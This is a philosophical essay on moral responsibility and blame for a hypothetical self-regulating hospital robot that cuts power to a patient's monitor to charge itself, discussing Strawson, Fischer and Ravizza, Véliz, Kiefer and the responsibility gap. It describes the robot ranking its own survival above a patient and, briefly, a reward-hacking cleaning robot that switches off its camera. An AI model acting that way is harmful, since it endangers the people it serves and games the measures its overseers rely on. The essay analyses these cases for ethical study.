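Someone might call a robot malicious for lowering its drive by making a patient worse, yet hesitate to blame it. Similarly, nurses may call a confused patient's bite vicious without thinking that he has to answer for it. Blame is the most demanding of the five verdicts, and the one that best fits the sceptic's premise that an agent must be able to examine its reasons. But philosophers disagree about what a blameworthy agent needs, and some of the requirements they propose are ones that a homeostatic system might meet and a pure reasoner might not.

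### Resenting and managing

Gary Watson argued in 1996 that responsibility has two faces, attributability and accountability. Conduct is attributable to a person when it expresses ends and values he has adopted, and so shows him to be brave, petty or careless. He is accountable for it when other people are entitled to demand that he act differently, and to respond with anger or sanctions if he doesn't. In one of Watson's examples, a woman betrays her own ideals by taking a dull, safe job. Her timidity is attributable to her, but nobody can hold her to account for it, because she had no obligation to anyone to choose a braver career. Floridi uses "accountable" in a weaker sense, to mean only that an agent is the source of a good or an evil.

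On the night its charging point failed, the hospital robot put its own charge before everything else, which could be taken to show what the robot is like. Its engineers set that ranking, but this doesn't settle the question by itself, because the porter's values came partly from his parents. Unlike the robot, the porter can stand by his values or disown them. Whether he is ashamed the next morning of having warmed his feet or shrugs it off, he is taking a position on what moved him. Robots A, B and C have no position on their set points, so what happened that night is attributable to them only in the causal sense that a flood is attributable to a worn pipe.

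Accountability can involve sanctions, and Watson thought it fair to impose this burden only on someone who had a reasonable opportunity to avoid it. Anyone held accountable must also be able to understand a demand as a demand.

P. F. Strawson had made a similar point in a 1962 lecture, *Freedom and Resentment*. If a stranger treads on your hand, it hurts as much whether he slipped or meant to show contempt, but you will resent it only if he meant contempt. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness respond to the good or ill will that people show one another. Sometimes we drop our resentment because of a fact about the incident, such as that someone pushed the stranger, and sometimes because of a fact about the person, such as that he is a small child or has lost touch with reality. In the second case, we may take what Strawson called the objective attitude and treat him as someone to manage,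 cure or train.

The staff can manage the robot by changing a rule, putting a guard over the socket or sending the robot back to its maker, but they can't ask it what it thought it was doing.

Letras Libres' *¿Pueden ser responsables las máquinas?* (2023) discusses whether punishing a machine would be a farce and, if so, how machines differ from animals, which people sometimes punish without holding them morally responsible. On Strawson's account, an owner who scolds a dog is usually training it. The hospital could likewise train robot B by cutting off its charge whenever it used the bedside socket. This wouldn't be a farce, because robot B would learn to go elsewhere, but the hospital wouldn't be blaming it.

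Letras Libres also mentions evidence that people tend to attribute some responsibility to autonomous robots. Strawson's account doesn't imply that robots would be responsible if enough people resented them. He explains responsibility through the attitudes that people actually take to one another, but that practice includes grounds for giving up resentment. A motorist who is furious with the driver ahead stops being furious when she learns that he has had a stroke. Learning that robot A's controller has two readings and a handful of rules should have much the same effect.

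### Varying the reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza tried to identify the kind of control that responsible people have. They ask whether the mechanism that produces an action, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible urge, responds to reasons. This involves receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to choose and act on them. They test this by keeping the mechanism the same, changing the reasons and seeing whether the action changes.

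Fischer and Ravizza set a higher standard for recognising reasons (receptivity) than for acting on them (reactivity). The agent must recognise reasons in a pattern that other people can understand, and some of those reasons must be moral. A porter who would leave the monitor alone only if its cable were purple doesn't meet this condition, even though one consideration would stop him.

They think reactivity requires only that the agent would act on a sufficient reason in one possible situation. Suppose the porter knows that he should look for another socket but can't be bothered. If he would have looked with the ward sister watching, he can act on reasons, so he is to blame for ignoring this one. Alfred Mele objected with the case of an agoraphobic man who would leave his house if it were on fire, but not for his daughter's wedding. It is far from clear that he is able to go to the wedding.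 The objection matters for judging people with phobias and addictions, but it doesn't affect the robots, because they already fail at receptivity.

To see why, suppose all three robots are low on charge and heading for the bedside socket, and another live socket is farther away. The table shows what happens when we change only one fact. We assume robot C's model of the ward includes the change.

| The one change | Does robot A switch sockets? | Does robot B? | Does robot C? |
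|---|---|---|---|
| The bedside socket goes dead | Yes | After failing to charge there | Yes |
| The bedside socket charges at a quarter of the speed | No | After some slow charges | Yes |
| A nurse unplugs anything she finds there | No | After several failures | Yes |
| The patient becomes much more ill | No | No | No |
| The patient begs it to stop | No | No | No |

Robot C responds quickly and sensibly to facts about its own charge, but facts about the patient affect its behaviour only if they bear on whether its charging will be interrupted. It continues charging if the monitor goes dark and nobody comes, but goes elsewhere if the lead powers only a reading lamp and an annoyed visitor will unplug the robot. A decent porter would keep his heater off the monitor's lead even if nobody would ever find out, and would use the lamp's lead if nobody needed the lamp.

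The robots would pass a less demanding test. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) uses Fischer and Ravizza's notion of weak reasons-responsiveness, which requires only that an agent could recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and act on it, in at least one alternative situation. If predicting a slow charge counts as recognising a reason, robot C passes. If detecting a full battery also counts, robot A passes too, because it stays put when it has no need to charge. Even a thermostat might pass on that reading. Weak responsiveness may help decide what counts as an agent, which is Sekatskaya's main question, but it is not enough for blame.

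Sekatskaya lists responsiveness to reasons as one of five features of genuine digital agency, along with self-preservation, starting actions unprompted, psychological continuity and a stable personality. She argues that language models already respond to reasons to some extent, because no fixed procedure tells them how to be helpful, honest and harmless when these aims conflict. People face the same difficulty when a friend asks for their opinion of a mediocre novel the friend has written. In animals, the ability to start an action came before complex reasoning, but language models learned to reason from human text and might do nothing until prompted. The hospital robot is more like a simple animal. It starts its own journeys and looks after itself, but neither ability makes it more receptive to the patient's danger.

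List similarly distinguishes free will from responsibility. Robot C may have free will in his sense, which requires goal-directed agency, alternatives and control. But he uses the concept of free will to describe and explain what a system does, whereas he treats responsibility as a normative concept. Responsibility also requires a capacity for moral cognition, which he thinks non-human animals largely lack. For example, evidence that a defendant was awake and in control of his movements might rule out sleepwalking without showing that he could tell right from wrong.

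List and the philosopher Philip Pettit set out three conditions for holding an agent responsible, which Dai (2024) applies to AI in *Beyond Personhood*. The agent must face a choice that matters normatively, be able to understand and judge the options in normative terms, and control which option it takes. Dai doubts that a robot arm moving a bowl to a sink clearly meets the first two conditions, even if a sophisticated model guides it. Robot C's choice of socket matters a great deal to the patient, and C controls which socket it uses, but it can't judge that one choice would be wrong.

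### The comparison with psychopaths

This may be too lenient, since we don't usually excuse people who seem unmoved by others' suffering. Psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness and often by impulsive behaviour, is the closest human comparison to robot C. A person with psychopathic traits may plan well, know what will hurt someone and use that knowledge only to get what he wants.

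Semler discusses the philosopher Elisa Aaltola's argument that moral agency requires affective empathy, the ability to share what someone else is feeling. Aaltola distinguishes this from cognitive empathy, the ability to represent the feeling. Psychopaths tend to have plenty of cognitive empathy but little affective empathy. Autistic people, according to the research Aaltola uses, tend to show the opposite pattern, and they can be perfectly good moral agents. If she is right, giving robot C a more accurate model of the patient's mind would bring it no closer to being blameworthy.

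Semler thinks the evidence allows other explanations. Psychopaths may understand morality well enough but lack the motivation to follow it, in which case they are still moral agents, though bad ones. Or they may not be moral agents for a reason unrelated to empathy, such as poor rational control over their behaviour.

Experiments have not settled how much psychopaths understand about morality. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair asked offenders whether various misdeeds would still be wrong if the rules allowed them. Most people say that hitting another child would still be wrong but that talking in class wouldn't. The psychopaths in Blair's study unexpectedly tended to call both kinds of act wrong whatever the rules, perhaps because they wanted to seem reformed. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried to remove this incentive by telling prisoners how many of the acts on a list most people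 considered wrong regardless of the rules. Prisoners with high overall psychopathy scores then sorted the acts about as well as the others did. Sorting acts correctly may not take much understanding, though, since someone could learn which acts other people condemn without seeing why.

Watson later applied his two faces of responsibility to this dispute. He held that a psychopath's cruelty is attributable to him because it expresses his character and values, but that he is not accountable for it if he can't recognize that other people have claims on him. Matthew Talbert disagreed, arguing that a psychopath can deserve blame because he judges that his victim's suffering is no reason to stop. Talbert held that this judgement is insulting whether or not the psychopath could have made a better one.

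Robot C is not blameworthy on any of these views. It doesn't knowingly break a moral rule. Nor does it judge the patient's suffering unimportant, since it doesn't consider the suffering at all when it compares the sockets. If psychopaths are not accountable because they can't recognize moral claims, that excuse applies much more strongly to C. Talbert comes closest to blaming it, because he doesn't require the agent to be able to recognize the moral reason, but he still requires a judgement about other people that C doesn't make.

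### The sentience requirement

A simpler explanation is that the robot isn't to blame because it feels nothing. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that algorithms are not moral agents because they lack sentience. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being physically identical to a person but without experiences. An algorithm isn't physically like a person, but Véliz thinks it could resemble a zombie by acting as though it had morals while feeling nothing. To understand what it means to hurt someone, one must have felt pain. An algorithm might have a list of weighted values, but it wouldn't value anything, so it couldn't act for moral reasons.

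Himma reaches a similar conclusion by considering what praise and censure are for. A moral agent must be able to choose freely and to know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong involves having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant and applying it correctly in clear cases. These requirements don't explicitly include consciousness, but Himma finds it irrational to praise or censure something that could never feel pride or shame, however sophisticated its computations.

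Semler replies that moral agency requires four capacities, and that a being could have all of them without being conscious:

- Action: the agent can do things intentionally, on the basis of beliefs, desires and intentions.
- Moral concepts: it can use concepts such as wrongness accurately and flexibly, and can tell moral norms from mere conventions.
- Responsiveness to moral reasons: it can notice what matters morally, treat it as a reason and change its decision accordingly.
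- Moral understanding: it grasps why acts are right or wrong and can apply the explanation to new cases.

People can believe, without feeling anything in particular, that Switzerland is a country, so beliefs don't seem to require experience. Feelings help people notice moral reasons, but they can also mislead. Someone who reached sound moral decisions without them would still be responding to reasons. Semler explains understanding using a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, which includes following someone else's explanation of why an act is wrong and giving one in one's own words. A porter who understands why he mustn't cut the power to a monitor could work out for himself why he mustn't park his trolley on an oxygen tube.

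Véliz thinks that people who have felt some pleasure and pain can extend that experience to others, and so can take into account kinds of pain they have never felt. Semler doubts that this extension explains much. Someone who has been sad can easily misjudge what depression is like, and nobody knows what it is like for an octopus to suffer, yet we understand why it is wrong to make one suffer. So she asks why it wouldn't be enough to know that pain is bad for those who feel it.

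Semler also imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong and offers to compensate the victim. This case is difficult for Véliz, because the zombie can do much of what we want from people when we blame them. Himma can answer it more easily by saying that an apology lacks what matters if the zombie cannot feel remorse. Semler concedes that defenders of theories of responsibility that emphasise emotions, including Strawson's, will resist her conclusion. She also accepts that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. Her argument therefore shows that the sentience requirement needs a better defence than it has had, but it does not show that anyone could build such a zombie.

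The hospital robot, robot C, isn't to blame whichever side is right. On a generous view of planning, it can act intentionally, but it has no concept of wrongness, doesn't respond to moral reasons and can't follow an explanation of why it should have left the socket alone. Semler herself says that young children, animals, cash machines and simple chatbots don't qualify as moral agents on her account. Even if robot C felt something like hunger when its charge ran low, it would still lack three of the four capacities.

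### Having something to lose

A responsible agent might nevertheless need feeling as well as reasoning, in which case homeostasis could help make an agent responsible. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio observed that people usually define machine intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without specifying whose goals they are. They proposed giving a machine its own overriding goal of self-preservation, as living things have. Man later trained the food-sharing agents with Yoshida.

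According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, Man and Damasio think today's robots lack feelings because they aren't designed to represent their internal states in a way that would let them experience those states. A robot that could sense threats to its existence might develop an equivalent of feelings that would guide it towards survival.

The hospital robot already measures two variables that affect its survival and acts on the measurements, yet we can explain everything it does without mentioning feelings. Man and Damasio might answer that a battery reading is too crude, and that a soft body full of sensors would give the controller much richer information about damage. That would make the controller's model of the body more detailed, but showing that the machine felt anything would take a further argument. Their proposal may be right about how feelings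 evolved in animals, but nobody has shown that building a vulnerable, self-regulating machine produces them.

In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) asks the more basic question of what it takes for a system to value anything. A digital computer suppresses small fluctuations in its hardware so that each component reliably represents a one or a zero, and its program could run equally well on another machine. According to Kiefer, the physical processes that keep a living thing alive also make up its thoughts and desires. Some researchers call this mortal computation, because the software dies with the hardware. Kiefer argues that only systems of this kind originate their own movements and so have desires and values.

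Simulated agents may exploit their reward in ways their designers didn't intend, which is one sign that they lack values. A cleaning robot rewarded for detecting no mess might switch off its camera. Kiefer accepts that people do similar things when they take drugs, but thinks that a pure reward-seeker has no possible grounds for refusing to do them. However, a coupled agent that evaluated its future states with its present drive would have such grounds, because it would refuse to press a button that stopped its partner's hunger from mattering to it. So this problem may depend on how the agent plans rather than what it is made of.

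Kiefer does not think homeostasis is enough. A homeostatic objective may be harder to exploit if many parts of the system share in regulation, but an objective that exists only in code is still a fixed rule for a simulated agent. By this standard, the hospital robot values nothing, even though its battery can really go flat, because the staff could copy its controller into a new body. Kiefer supports this view with arguments from physics and biology, not an experiment comparing the two kinds of machine. Functionalists such as Sekatskaya, who hold that mental states depend on what they do rather than what they are made of, would reject this view.

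Even if Kiefer is right about valuing, responsibility requires much more. Nobody blames plankton for what they do, though Kiefer accepts that they have the same basic kind of motivation as people.

Still, having something to lose might matter for blame in two ways. A being that can be badly off might better understand the harm it does to others, as Véliz believes. Accountability also involves sanctions, which mean little to a being that nothing can harm. If a court fined Semler's zombie, the zombie would know that it had less money, but it is unclear in what sense it would be worse off.

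A homeostatic system has something to lose, at least in a functional sense. The hospital could keep robot B's charge low for a week after the incident, which would keep its drive high the whole time. But robot B wouldn't connect that week with having wronged anyone, just as a puppy that learns to avoid beehives doesn't think it wronged the bees. Vulnerability may therefore help make an agent accountable, but only if the agent can reason.

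### Commitments and designers

Alternatively, the robot may not be responsible because its actions aren't its own in the right way. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that responsibility requires commitment, and applies this to language models. Someone who intends to keep a promise sees herself as committed to a future act. She can tell afterwards whether she kept it, and can own up to breaking it. A person who knocks over a lamp during an epileptic seizure has expressed no commitment, so blame would be out of place.

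Keshet thinks that an agent can make a commitment only if its states mean something to the agent itself and it can regard its actions as its own. A thermometer that shows 22 °C in a freezing room has malfunctioned but isn't mistaken, because the reading means something only to the people who use it. On this account, language models select each word from a learned probability distribution, and adding randomness to the selection doesn't make it a decision. A model may write that people ought to keep promises and later defend breaking them, without treating either claim as binding.

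This last observation is weaker evidence than it seems, because people also contradict themselves and because Keshet's claim that a model can't reconcile its statements rests mainly on how models work. Sekatskaya objects to inferences of this kind, arguing that we can't tell from the task of predicting the next word what sort of internal process a model has developed to do it. Neither argument is about homeostatic systems, but Keshet also suggests that a model trained only on text lacks the contact with the world that could give its words meaning. The robot has that contact, and its low battery reading matters to its own operation. If that makes the reading mean something to the robot, the robot meets part of the first requirement. It still can't regard going to the bedside socket as its own act, let alone regret it.

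Fischer and Ravizza similarly require what they call ownership. As people grow up, they take responsibility for the mechanisms that produce their actions by coming to see that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly react to what they do. A child learns this partly because adults treat her as though she were a little more responsible than she is. Treating robot C this way would have no such effect, because its model of the ward does not represent the robot as something that others could fairly blame.

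Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that moral agents don't need to be conscious but must be both responsive to moral reasons and autonomous, and that artificial agents normally aren't both at once. A machine that gets its moral answers from someone else may respond well to moral reasons without being responsible for its responses. Robot D, which stores its engineers' sentence about patients' safety, at best resembles this machine. Robots A, B and C don't respond to moral reasons at all, and they aren't clearly autonomous in the relevant sense, since their designers fixed their goals.

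It is hard to say why being designed would undermine autonomy when being shaped by parents, teachers and natural selection doesn't. List points out that if free will required control over everything that shaped a person's character, nobody would have it. Gudmunsen allows that some kinds of design might produce autonomous agents, but thinks the most promising way to produce artificial moral agents is to let them evolve. A self-maintaining artificial organism might then acquire ends that no engineer had chosen. It would be more autonomous than the hospital robot, but it wouldn't necessarily respond to moral reasons, since bacteria also evolved ends of their own and don't respond to such reasons.

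### Who answers for the robot

If the robot can't be held responsible for the ten minutes without a monitor, other people may have to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that traditional accounts describe people whose actions have direct and well-defined consequences, and that technology complicates this. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can control it or at least predict what it will do. If it changes its own rules in use, they may lose so much control that blaming them would be unfair, and since we can't blame the machine either, there would be nobody to hold responsible.

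AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes a responsibility gap from the ordinary difficulty of finding out which of several people made a mistake, and challenges the claim that AI creates such gaps. Much of what went wrong on the ward looks like the ordinary difficulty, since someone bought the robot, someone overloaded the lead and someone failed to repair the usual charging point. Robot A certainly creates no gap, because anyone who read its rules could have predicted that it would go to the nearest live socket.

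Robot B is closer to what Matthias had in mind, since its designers couldn't have known which sockets it would learn to use. But they could have known the risk. Suppose that 3 of the hospital's 40 sockets share a lead with medical equipment, and that robot B tries a socket at random each night while it is learning. The chance that it avoids all three for 30 nights is (37/40)³⁰, or about 10 per cent, so there is about a 90 per cent chance that it uses at least one within a month, even though nobody can say which night.

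The same is true of robot C. Its designers may be unable to predict its plans, but they know that it will give weight only to charge and temperature. The gap is therefore narrower for a simple homeostatic system than for a machine whose goals are unclear, because it is easier to foresee what the simple system will disregard.

Some harm will still occur that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. In England, the Animals Act 1971 makes the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species liable for the damage it does, even if the keeper was not careless. If a tiger escapes and injures someone, the victim can claim damages without anyone having to decide whether a person or the tiger was at fault. A hospital that lets a self-regulating robot move among patients could accept liability on the same terms.

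Matthias could reply that this settles who pays but not who deserves blame, since a careful keeper may have done nothing wrong. That is true, but it isn't obvious that someone must deserve blame for every harm. When lightning strikes a careful farmer's barn, we don't conclude that our theory of responsibility is incomplete. The patient can reasonably ask someone to explain what happened, compensate him and prevent it from happening again. An animal's keeper can do all of this without being at fault.

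The comparison with animals has limits. A tiger usually has one keeper, and people know roughly what tigers do. A robot has designers, sellers, installers and operators, who may each know only part of how it works. Its designers bear more responsibility than a tiger's keeper because they chose its drives, while the keeper did not choose the tiger's. Keshet likewise leaves responsibility for language models with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them. Letras Libres reports the criticism that attempts to make machines responsible often clumsily shift responsibility away from the companies and people behind them. If the hospital's report on that night blamed only the robot, nobody would have a reason to check the other extension leads.
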